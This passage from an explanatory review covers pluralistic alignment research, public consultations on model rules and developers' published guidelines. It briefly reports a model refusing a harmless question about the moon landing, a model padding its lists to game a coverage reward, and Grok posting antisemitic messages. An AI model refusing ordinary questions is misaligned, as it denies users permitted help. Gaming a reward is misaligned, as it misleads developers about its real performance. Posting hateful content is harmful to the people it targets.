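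Suppose 60 people prefer the reply "hostile" and 40 prefer "teasing". The Bradley–Terry gap between the scores is ln(60/40), so training multiplies the odds of "hostile" by (60/40)^(1/τ). If the starting model gave the two replies equally often, a weight of τ = 1 would produce "hostile" 60% of the time, matching the split among people. A weight of 0.1, a common choice, would produce it 98% of the time. A low weight therefore narrows the range of answers even when the reward model matches the split perfectly, in addition to any effect the Borda count has on the scores.

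*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the optimal policy for two outcomes and concludes that standard training vastly over-represents the majority. It points out that this also happens to harmless variation. Training can make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly every time, even if people hardly care which it uses.

Real models don't always follow this pattern. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give more varied answers than the human texts they should match, and that further training on examples can correct either too much or too little variety. It also notes that the stage at which variety shrinks differs between model families. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence on both sides of the dispute. Preference-trained models keep more variety if one counts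 only high-quality outputs, which supports Lake and colleagues. But raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, doesn't restore the variety that training removed.

### Personas and community models

The least invasive way to widen the range of a model's answers is to change its prompt. A developer can tell the model to answer as a series of different people, but variety alone does not show that these simulated people resemble real ones. Murthy and colleagues found that putting unrelated or scrambled text before a question increased variety more than describing a person did.

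*Demographic Pluralism*, from September 2026, tests personas against real survey results. It estimates how a country's people would answer a question without training the model on anybody's answers. The method groups people by age, gender and whichever of education, religion and ethnicity a language model thinks matter for the question. It lists every combination of these attributes and estimates the size of each group by multiplying national percentages. If 20% of people are over 65 and 30% have a degree, it estimates that 6% are graduates over 65, which is too high in a country whose universities expanded recently. A model removes implausible groups, writes a persona for each of the others and gives each persona several perspectives on the question. From each perspective, a model assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The method averages these probabilities within each group and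 then across groups.

For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models tested, using several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance between its predictions and countries' real answers from 0.31 to 0.21. The researchers also compared its predictions with the real answers of survey respondents who matched each group, such as women of a certain age and religion. They could do this for 79% of the groups, and using several perspectives reduced the distance for those groups from 0.38 to 0.27.

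That is some evidence against the worst kind of stereotyping, in which everyone in a group thinks alike. But a method can predict a group's answers fairly well even from clichéd personas. The filter for implausible combinations can also delete real minorities, as *Demographic Pluralism* acknowledges. The predictions were best when every group counted equally, whatever its size, because the method tended to be less accurate for larger groups and giving them less weight reduced the error. This improvement in accuracy doesn't show that small groups deserve equal weight.

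An earlier approach, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), adds models instead of personas. It pairs a large general model with several small models, each trained on text from one community. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) describes three ways to combine them. For Overton pluralism, the large model summarises the community models' comments in one response. For steerable pluralism, it selects one community model and bases its answer on that model's comment. For distributional pluralism, the system combines the probabilities that the community models assign to each answer.

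A developer can add a missing community this way without retraining the large model, but someone must first collect enough text from that community. To represent the readers who know the sender of "Nice work, genius", for example, a company would need a large collection of its employees' messages. People who belong to several communities are also hard to assign to one.

*Demographic Pluralism* compares both approaches with a method by Cao and colleagues, who train the model directly on survey results. None of the test questions appeared in the training data. The table shows the distance from the real answers, so lower numbers are better.

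| Method | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the country in the prompt | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Combine community models | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Train on survey results | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Use demographic personas | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Training on survey results gave both the best and the worst scores, and on Qwen2.5-7B it did much worse than simply naming the country. Personas were more dependable, though the size of their advantage over community models is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-7B, personas reduced the distance by 24.5% on the full set of questions but by only 12% on the random selection used for the table. The score for naming the country hardly changed between the two sets, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference.

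### Training on the spread of people's answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) first measured a different drawback of assistant training, a loss of what they call in-context steerability. This is a model's ability to revise its guesses using new information in the prompt. For example, a model that is given three of one person's survey answers should use them to revise its guess about the fourth. Three solved sums serve a different purpose, because they only prompt the model to do arithmetic it has already learned. A chatbot needs in-context steerability to interpret a message when the user pastes in five earlier ones from the same sender and explains how he meant each one.

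On tasks that needed this kind of revision, the assistant versions of three models were less accurate than their base versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. On ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, they were less accurate in two of 24 comparisons and more accurate in eight. Assistant training had therefore not damaged the general ability to learn from examples. Sorensen and colleagues suspect that it gives models expectations too strong for a few examples to shift, but leave that explanation to later work.

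Their remedy starts from the base model. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many answers from one source, such as one person's replies to a survey, in random order. The model learns to predict each answer under the logarithmic score. For the first answer it has only the description, so it does best by matching the distribution of people's answers. As it sees more of one person's answers, its predictions should fit that person more closely. For example, if a reader has heard sarcasm in five messages in a row, the model should give "hostile" a probability well above 60% for the sixth. The data come from more than 40 sources and include opinions, preferences between chatbot replies, poems and random numbers. Training on the data only once discourages the model from memorising particular answers.

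The researchers tested the trained models on data from sources they had not used in training. In one test, the models predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The table shows the results for Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The last column converts the logarithmic score into the typical (geometric average) probability that the model gave to a person's actual answer.

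| Version of Gemma 3 | First guess correct | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.1% | 22% |
| Assistant | 40.4% | 1.7% |
| Spectrum Tuning | 42.6% | 26% |

The assistant's top answer was correct almost as often as the other models', but it gave the remaining answers almost no probability. In 15 comparisons on multiple-choice tests, Spectrum Tuning beat the base model 14 times on the logarithmic score, but on accuracy it won three times and lost twice. On free-text tasks, the two mostly tied. Spectrum Tuning therefore preserves the base model's flexibility more than it adds to it.

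It also doesn't produce a finished chatbot. The training data are lists of answers instead of conversations, and the starting model hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests as the assistant has. Gemma's assistant version was more accurate at predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer (44.6% against 38.6%). A developer would still have to add assistant training without undoing the gain.

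*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, October 2026) examined side effects more closely. Jo trained a very small model, with one billion parameters, on the distributions of human answers. Jo prefers training on recorded answers to combining community models, objecting that the latter assumes, without testing, that each model represents its community well.

One dataset contained about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. Jo measured how far along the scale of options the model's answers would have to move to match people's. This distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen. Using the best single temperature for all questions reduced it only to 0.17. Temperature can flatten or sharpen probabilities but can't change their order, so it can't correct a model that ranks the answers wrongly.

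When Jo trained the model on one topic and tested it on another, its predictions also improved in nearly every case, and they improved most when the topics were related. For example, training on questions about COVID-19 or politics improved its predictions about trust in institutions.

Open-ended answers were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people answer prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read." On new questions, the total variation distance fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. The model still gave none of the human answers on about a fifth of these questions, down from 30%.

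The model trained on multiple-choice opinions got worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the model trained on *Family Feud* got better at it. But the *Family Feud* model cut off about a third of its short stories and often told the first half of a joke without the punchline. Jo describes this as a loss of creativity, but the unfinished jokes were more varied than the original model's. A simpler explanation may be that training on thousands of one- or two-word answers taught the model to stop early. If so, the damage came from the format of the data rather than from matching human proportions, and mixing in longer texts might prevent it. A model many times larger might react differently.

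### Rewarding a response for the views it covers

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) also train directly for Overton pluralism in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarding a model for fitting more views into one response. They started with a collection of everyday situations, each with several perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. After removing near-duplicate perspectives and adding new ones where too few remained, they had about 30,800 situations with at least five perspectives each.

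The model first learns a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary. It then writes several responses to each situation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward has three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5, depends on the share of the reference perspectives that the list matches. A small model that compares the meanings of sentences does the matching, and each listed perspective can match only one reference.
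- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, depends on how few of the listed perspectives repeat one another.
- **Format** is worth up to 0.2.

A well-formatted response that matches three of five references and repeats nothing therefore scores 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.7. Without the uniqueness reward, responses kept getting longer during training, apparently because the model was padding its list to get more matches. Adding the reward stabilized their length.

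This reward does not penalise perspectives that nobody holds. A list that covers all five references and adds "the sender is resigning" gets the same reward as a list that covers only those five. In Wu and Bodhwani's terms, the method trains for coverage but not for validity.

Training greatly improved results on new situations from the same collection. An automated check estimated the probability that a response contained each reference perspective and counted anything above 0.33 as a pass. Qwen3-8B passed 25.6% of the time when prompted for several perspectives, and 78.1% after training. GPT-5.4, a far larger model that received only the prompt, passed 52.4% of the time. However, 0.33 is a generous threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a different checking model, a smaller trained model passed only 32% of the time on situations with five perspectives, still well above the 13% for combined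 community models.

A language model wrote most of the references that Fu and colleagues call "human". OvertonBench is a harder test of whether the gains carry over, because people wrote its opinions. On its 60 questions, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428. The improvement extends to real people's views, but it is much smaller there. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored slightly higher with a good prompt, at 0.441.

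These scores also can't be compared with the 0.35 to 0.42 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported, because Fu and colleagues changed the automated judge's instructions. The original judge predicts whether a person would feel represented, while the new one checks only whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different definition. They argue that the original definition favours responses that take one side, which would be unfair to a model trained to present several. Their objection is reasonable, but the new scores don't show whether people would feel represented.

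Training did not seem to reduce usefulness. GPT-5.4 rated the trained Qwen3-8B at 4.7 out of 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and factual accuracy, compared with 4.4 for the same model with a prompt. The ratings did not cover safety, so a high score does not rule out harmful perspectives.

Other researchers reward variety across responses instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to produce different answers in different "modes" and rewards variety only if the answers are also good. This should discourage the model from giving worse answers just to be different.

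### Whose ratings, and how a team merges them

All these methods take the training data more or less as given. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed how the data were collected and processed. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to questions about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness and two other qualities. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. This is close to the ideal experiment, since each comparison begins with the same models and responses.

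People rated the same response differently in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues tried five ways of handling these disagreements and measured how much less toxic the trained models became.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
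| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that including more people's views makes models safer. But training on only unanimous items probably did poorly simply because discarding 85% of the items leaves little to learn from. Dataset size can't so easily explain the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both reduce each item to one label. If three people rate a response 1, 1 and 5 for toxicity, the majority rating is 1 and the average is about 2, so the average still partly reflects the third person's objection.

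But averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping every one, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed or how many did. The experiment is therefore better evidence for retaining the strength of minority objections than for preserving disagreement itself. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model has become pluralistic, because a model that gave everyone the same polite reply would score very well.

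Toxicity also fell more when the models learned from rating scales with more options. It fell by 0.242 with five options, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. Ali and colleagues made the shorter scales by merging or dropping answers from the five-point scale, so they did not test how people would have answered a yes-or-no question. When the models learned from ratings of both toxicity and emotional awareness, toxicity fell by 0.159, about a third less than when they learned from toxicity ratings alone.

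The choice of raters had smaller effects. Men gave lower toxicity ratings than women, and models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic responses, by 0.035. The paper reports that men found responses "18% less toxic", but this is a difference in odds. If 40% of women called a response toxic, about 35% of men would. Models trained on ratings from liberal or white participants scored about 0.05 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants, respectively.

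This last result does not show that some groups give better feedback. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than white participants did, so their ratings called for less change in the models. The scores for emotional awareness also came from another language model, GPT-4o-mini, whose standard is its own. Two experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but that does not show whether Black or conservative participants would agree. To find out, researchers would have to show the trained models' responses to the groups whose ratings were used to train them.

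## Public consultations and the choice of who is represented

Someone has to choose the people whose ratings are used to train a model, often without announcing the choice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that paid data workers supply the "human preferences" that guide alignment, while managers and clients often decide which values those workers should prioritise. By default, then, the people represented are workers following instructions. A developer who wants to choose more openly has at least five alternatives.

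### Five candidates

Users have a strong claim when an answer mainly affects them. Someone who wants help with a cover letter should get the tone he likes. The claim is weaker when the answer is about somebody else. If the recipient of "Nice work, genius" asks a chatbot what the message means, the sender also has an interest in the answer, even if he never uses the chatbot.

**Citizens of a country** have a claim to be represented when one rule covers everybody and nobody can opt out, as with a chatbot that answers questions about state benefits. Each person then gets an equal say, for the same reasons as in an election. But an equal say gives small groups little protection, and it is odd to consult only one country about a product that people use worldwide.

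**People affected by an output** may never use the system. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a language model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The notes affect patients and their families, carers and insurers. There is no formula for deciding which of these people to put first, but Ziems and colleagues suggest asking who has had little part in the design and who is most likely to be harmed.

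Members of a group that a text describes may recognise an insult that outsiders miss, and they suffer the harm if a moderator misses it too. Trained experts have a claim to be represented when an untrained reader could easily be wrong, as with a brain scan.

Users, citizens and affected people deserve a say because they live with the result, while experts deserve one because they know more. A group targeted by an insult often deserves a say for both reasons. Knowledge should count for more in deciding what the sender of a message meant, and living with the result should count for more in deciding which rule a workplace should adopt.

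The choice of whom to represent can reverse the answer. Suppose a forum comment contains a word that one small ethnic group knows as a slur and most outsiders take for harmless slang. The group makes up 2% of the public. If 90% of its members and 30% of outsiders call the comment hostile, then about 31% of the public does, so a moderator who follows the majority of the public leaves the comment up, while one who follows the majority of the group takes it down.

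If members of the group have reclaimed the word and use it affectionately among themselves, outsiders may also want to delete comments that the group finds friendly. Asking the targeted group can therefore make moderation more lenient as well as stricter.

### Juries with assigned seats

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues built a classifier that makes the operator state this choice. The operator specifies characteristics such as gender, race or political affiliation for each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. The model then predicts how each juror would judge a comment and derives a verdict from those predictions. In the slur example, the expected vote for removal is 30% with no group members on the jury, and each seat given to a group member instead of an outsider adds five percentage points. Four group members bring it to 50%, and a fifth creates a majority.

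The model learned from 107,620 social media comments. Five people rated each one from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), and the 17,280 raters also gave details about themselves. For a new comment, the system draws 100 juries that fit the operator's description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. The comment counts as toxic if the median is 1 or more. Drawing many juries also shows how much the verdict depends on which people are chosen.

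Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the designs. The people who had rated the original comments were 74% white, but the moderators gave about three-quarters of the jury seats to non-white jurors, 2.9 times their share of the raters. Most moderators wanted diversity or equal representation, and many gave extra seats to groups that the sample comments attacked.

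On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose decisions were reversed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

The choice of jurors probably doesn't explain the whole 13.6%. The standard classifier has a different design and uses no information about individual raters, so the two systems would probably disagree about some comments even if they represented the same people. Running the jury model with the dataset's own mix of raters would have separated the effect of the design from the effect of the choice of jurors. A reversal also doesn't show that the new decision is better, only that the choice of people matters.

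As with the winning system in the irony and sarcasm competition, raters' past judgments improved predictions more than their demographic details did. The standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding raters' demographic details reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each rater's identity, which lets the model learn from that person's other ratings, reduced it to 0.61. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding the rater's identity. Reserving a seat for a conservative woman gives an operator only limited information about how she will vote.

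Even so, the jury model was much more accurate for some groups. Its error was 0.65 points for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the standard classifier.

An explicit choice of jurors can still be a bad one. Gordon and colleagues point out that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and they warn that platforms could use a jury to avoid blame for their own decisions. They want operators to publish the make-up of their juries so that people can challenge it. Simulated jurors also cannot discuss a comment or change one another's minds, as real jurors can.

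### Who writes the questions and the answers

A jury model can include only people who are already in the data, and those people judged comments that somebody else had chosen. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants choose the subject. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each participant to start two conversations about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own opening messages, received answers from up to four models and rated those answers on a sliding scale.

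PRISM preserves disagreement by linking each rating to an anonymous profile of the person who gave it, so later researchers can merge the ratings however they like or not at all. People still preferred different answers within clusters of nearly identical questions, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked roughly whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test how much it matters who is consulted. They drew panels from the US participants, let each panel pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited different groups. Small panels were more likely than large ones to pick a model that suited people poorly. All-male panels tended to make worse choices for everyone else. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 white people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole but worse for people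 who were not white. An average over the whole population would therefore have hidden the harm.

No panel could have pleased everyone, because US participants chose even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

PRISM is a research dataset, and no developer promised to act on it. It includes only English speakers who do paid online tasks, and it leans towards white, Western and educated participants. Participants earned £9 an hour. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of participation "thin" because the people whose feedback makes these systems work rarely share in the profits.

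They also had no control over the answers they could choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that this limits what anyone can learn from their choices. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the models write only secular replies, no number of ratings will reveal the first group's preference.

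To measure the problem, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests and prepared three answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values and the third was balanced. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from emphasising security to emphasising self-expression. A fourth answer came straight from one of Meta's models. The researchers then scored the answers that 21 language models gave to the same requests.

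People's scores spread widely around the middle in every country, while all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values when tested in English. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both scales.

Some of the spread among people must be due to chance. Each person saw 20 requests, perhaps seven of them for each scale. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would score 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but could easily score 0.35 or 0.65. The survey therefore overstates how much people's values differ, though chance cannot explain why all the models lean the same way.

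Zhang, Milli and colleagues got more varied answers from a model by asking it to write four at once that "represent diverse values", rather than drawing four separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and with at least one security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so the dataset records disagreement about the same item. People also explained 44% of their choices in words.

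The dataset is public, but publishing it does not commit Meta to training its own products on it. It also covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or East Asia. In India, the initial survey was available only in Hindi and English, which left out people who read only Tamil or Bengali.

### From public votes to rules for a model

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on principles that the public had written. The project, a collaboration between Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, used a training method that doesn't rely only on human ratings. Instead, a model compares responses against a written list of principles, called a constitution.

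The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, such as whether it should put the needs of marginalised communities first. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own. The researchers kept 275 of the 1,127 statements that participants contributed, after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements that training on principles could not implement. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so.

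An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.72. A statement with 95% support in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.665 and be excluded, despite its large overall majority.

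*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is roughly right, although the formula is stricter than a simple majority because a statement needs at least 72% support in both groups. But this requirement protects only groups that the algorithm finds. If 20 participants from an ethnic minority were all in the smaller voting group of 386 and all opposed a statement, they would lower that group's support by only about five percentage points.

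The formula also excludes whatever people disagree about. This makes sense for a list of shared rules, but it leaves little guidance on contested cases. For example, participants supported a principle that answers should be "as unbiased and objective as possible", but this doesn't settle whether a chatbot should call "Nice work, genius" an insult. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

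The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

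On opinion surveys, the public's model matched the views of Americans less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. People who want a chatbot to stay neutral do not want it to answer as they would, so following the public's rules can move a model further from the distribution of the public's opinions.

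The exercise left out everyone outside the United States. It also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because such people had produced poor data in a pilot. The recruitment company's tools did not let the researchers balance the sample by race. The trained model was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

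OpenAI's collective alignment project, published in August 2025, started from rules the company had already written. OpenAI asked about a thousand people in various countries to rank responses on sensitive subjects, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Where the two differed, OpenAI decided what to do, adopting some changes and declining or postponing others. The sample was also too small to represent most of the participants' countries separately.

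### Aligned with whom

The exercises produced different targets because they asked different people different things. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that this is unavoidable. The argument uses the economic concept of a principal, someone who delegates a task to an agent. An AI system has many principals, including its developer, its users and the people its outputs affect, and it can be well aligned with some of them and badly aligned with others. As more people are included, they have almost no specific values in common, and the ideas they still share, such as fairness, are too vague to train on. LaCroix concludes that it makes no sense to call a complex, general-purpose system "aligned" without saying for whom.

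Conflict among principals is one of three sources of misalignment in this account. A system can also pursue a poor substitute for the real goal, or its principals may lack the information to check what it does. Predictive policing combines all three. Its stated goal is to reduce crime, but it learns from arrest records, which partly reflect where officers already patrol. People in heavily policed areas are harmed most by the resulting error and have the least power to correct it.

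Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by seeking agreement on a fair procedure instead of on values. LaCroix replies that a fair procedure addresses only the conflict among principals. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, even if a thousand Americans were the right people to ask and the vote was perfectly fair, the model might still not have followed the principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it did, and the participants had no way to check.

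Once a researcher names the hundred readers of the office message and asks a model to match their interpretations, anyone can measure how far the model falls short. LaCroix therefore overstates the case in saying that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex goals. But the measurement cannot show whether the researcher chose the right readers.

### Fair procedures and plural outcomes

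In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of pluralism and argues that evaluators must judge them separately. **Outcome pluralism** concerns what a system produces, such as several readings of a message. **Procedural pluralism** concerns who has authority over the categories, the evidence, how judgments are merged, and later revisions.

Plural outcomes do not require an open procedure. A company could train a chatbot to give all three readings of "Nice work, genius" without consulting anybody. An open procedure can also lead to a single answer, for example if employees debated and voted on a rule for workplace messages, with a right of appeal, and ended up banning sarcasm altogether.

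A consultation can begin with open-ended input and still narrow the range of views used in training, as a project in Montréal shows. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) reports on two years of work with 30 community organisations to adapt an image generator for designing public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. People then compared pairs of images on these criteria, producing 37,710 comparisons, and training used the majority choice for each pair.

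In a later workshop, residents made 2,100 more judgments. They preferred the adapted model in 700 and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The adapted model was thus preferred in 70% of the judgments that had a winner, but in only a third of the total. Residents had helped choose the criteria, but majority votes on pairs of images still cannot show why someone voted neutral, which might be because of indifference, inner conflict or the difficulty of judging safety from a picture.

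Because these are Mushkani's own projects, they illustrate the distinction but don't test it independently. Mushkani also has no evidence yet that the audit proposed in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* leads to better decisions. But the audit is a useful way to examine how much power participants had in any consultation. They may only have been able to speak, or they may have helped define the categories, been able to stop a release, or had a right of appeal that obliged a named person to respond.

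By this standard, the claim that participation makes a system legitimate has only modest support. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had real influence over the experimental model, because its principles were lightly edited versions of their own statements. But the researchers chose which statements to keep, and the design did not oblige Anthropic to use the result. Huang and colleagues treat the low polarisation as a good sign for legitimacy. On a typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed differed by about 75 percentage points. However, people readily agree on broad statements about honesty or respect, and the researchers did not ask a new sample of Americans whether they would accept a chatbot that followed these rules.

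A defender of consultation can reply that it was only meant to inform. Anthropic did learn that people cared more about accessibility than its own constitution had suggested, which was useful even if it bound no one. But a company that consults people only to inform itself should not describe the result as the public's decision. For that, participants would need some power to make the company act, or at least explain why it did not.

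### Expertise and exclusion

A majority is sometimes worse at interpreting a text than a small group of trained people. The study of annotators' explanations found that a few trained people who know the reasons for a label can spot mistakes better than a crowd's votes can. If a chatbot has to say what a medical note implies, asking a few doctors is more sensible than polling a thousand patients.

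Experts also disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they examined. It also isn't always obvious who the experts are. If a contract depends on what ordinary people would understand by a phrase, they are the best source of evidence. The relevant experts on a comment containing an obscure slur may be members of the group it insults. An expert's authority is also limited to their expertise, so a doctor can say what a treatment is likely to do but not how much pain a patient should accept for another year of life.

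Some views may deserve no weight at all. Kirk and colleagues note that people's preferences can harm others, and that short-sighted or badly informed preferences can harm the people who hold them. Mushkani accepts that a plural system needs limits, for example to exclude a measure of safety that counts the mere presence of marginalised people as a danger. But whoever sets a limit should identify the excluded claim, give the reason, say who made the decision and provide a way to appeal. Dissenting views should stay on record where that is safe. Huang and colleagues met part of this standard by setting their moderation rules in advance and publishing the anonymised data.

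It also helps to exclude judgments made for a bad reason instead of excluding the people who made them. In the earlier example, 20 of the 60 readers who heard an insult in "Nice work, genius" did so only because the sender had a foreign name. A company can set those 20 judgments aside and still count the same readers on every other message. It still needs an appeal process, because a manager who dislikes complaints about his own jokes may call the people who complain prejudiced.

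## Developers' rules, government rules and audits of deployed chatbots

Few people who use a chatbot ever took part in a consultation about it. The views they see depend mostly on its developer's rules and, in US government offices, also on purchasing rules. Written rules only describe intended behavior, so researchers and journalists also test what chatbots do. Two such tests in 2026 led to nearly opposite conclusions about OpenAI's models.

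### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and keeps revising it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on how Claude should behave. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) reports that the document dates from 21 January 2026, has 84 pages and addresses Claude as its main reader.

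The table compares these texts with a US executive order from July 2025. The Model Spec row follows the version of February 2025.

| Text | Contested questions | The model's own opinions | Settled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec | Describe the significant views in their strongest form, with attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence | Usually take no stance on moral questions, but condemn violations of basic rights | State the evidence and avoid false balance |
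| Claude's constitution | Give balanced information in neutral words, and be able to argue a view in terms its holders would accept | Generally don't volunteer opinions on divisive issues | Say plainly what the evidence shows, even if it is unwelcome |
| US executive order | Be neutral and nonpartisan, and don't favour "ideological dogmas" | Developers may not build in partisan judgments on purpose unless the user asks for them or can easily see them | Be truthful, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete |

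The two companies have similar aims but measure balance differently. One gives each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted. For the hundred readers of "Nice work, genius", this would give the insult reading twice as much space as the teasing reading and six times as much as the praise reading. Claude's constitution sets no such shares. Its standard is whether the people who hold a view would recognise it in Claude's description, which is closer to what Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked their participants.

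Neither company's default is fixed. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, so users can override it. Developers can too, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. A campaign could therefore build a partisan chatbot on the same model, and an audit of ChatGPT wouldn't reveal it.

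TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* makes a more basic objection, that OpenAI is naive or disingenuous to imply that "important context" can be separated from controversy. This seems right for many political questions. For example, disagreement about policing includes disagreement about whether an answer should mention race.

Other developers have published less detailed rules. Google says its Gemini app should offer a range of views when a user asks for an opinion without stating their own. Meta, releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, said it wanted the model to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. xAI publishes the standing instructions that Grok receives before each conversation. In July 2025 they included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic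 messages. A company can change such instructions faster than it can retrain a model on a new constitution.

Writing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that its models followed the rules better than they had the previous May, but still had "significant room for growth". Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

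### Rules for federal purchases

President Trump's order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't regulate what companies offer to the public, but a company that wants government contracts has a reason to train one model that satisfies both markets. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic published its own neutrality test while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

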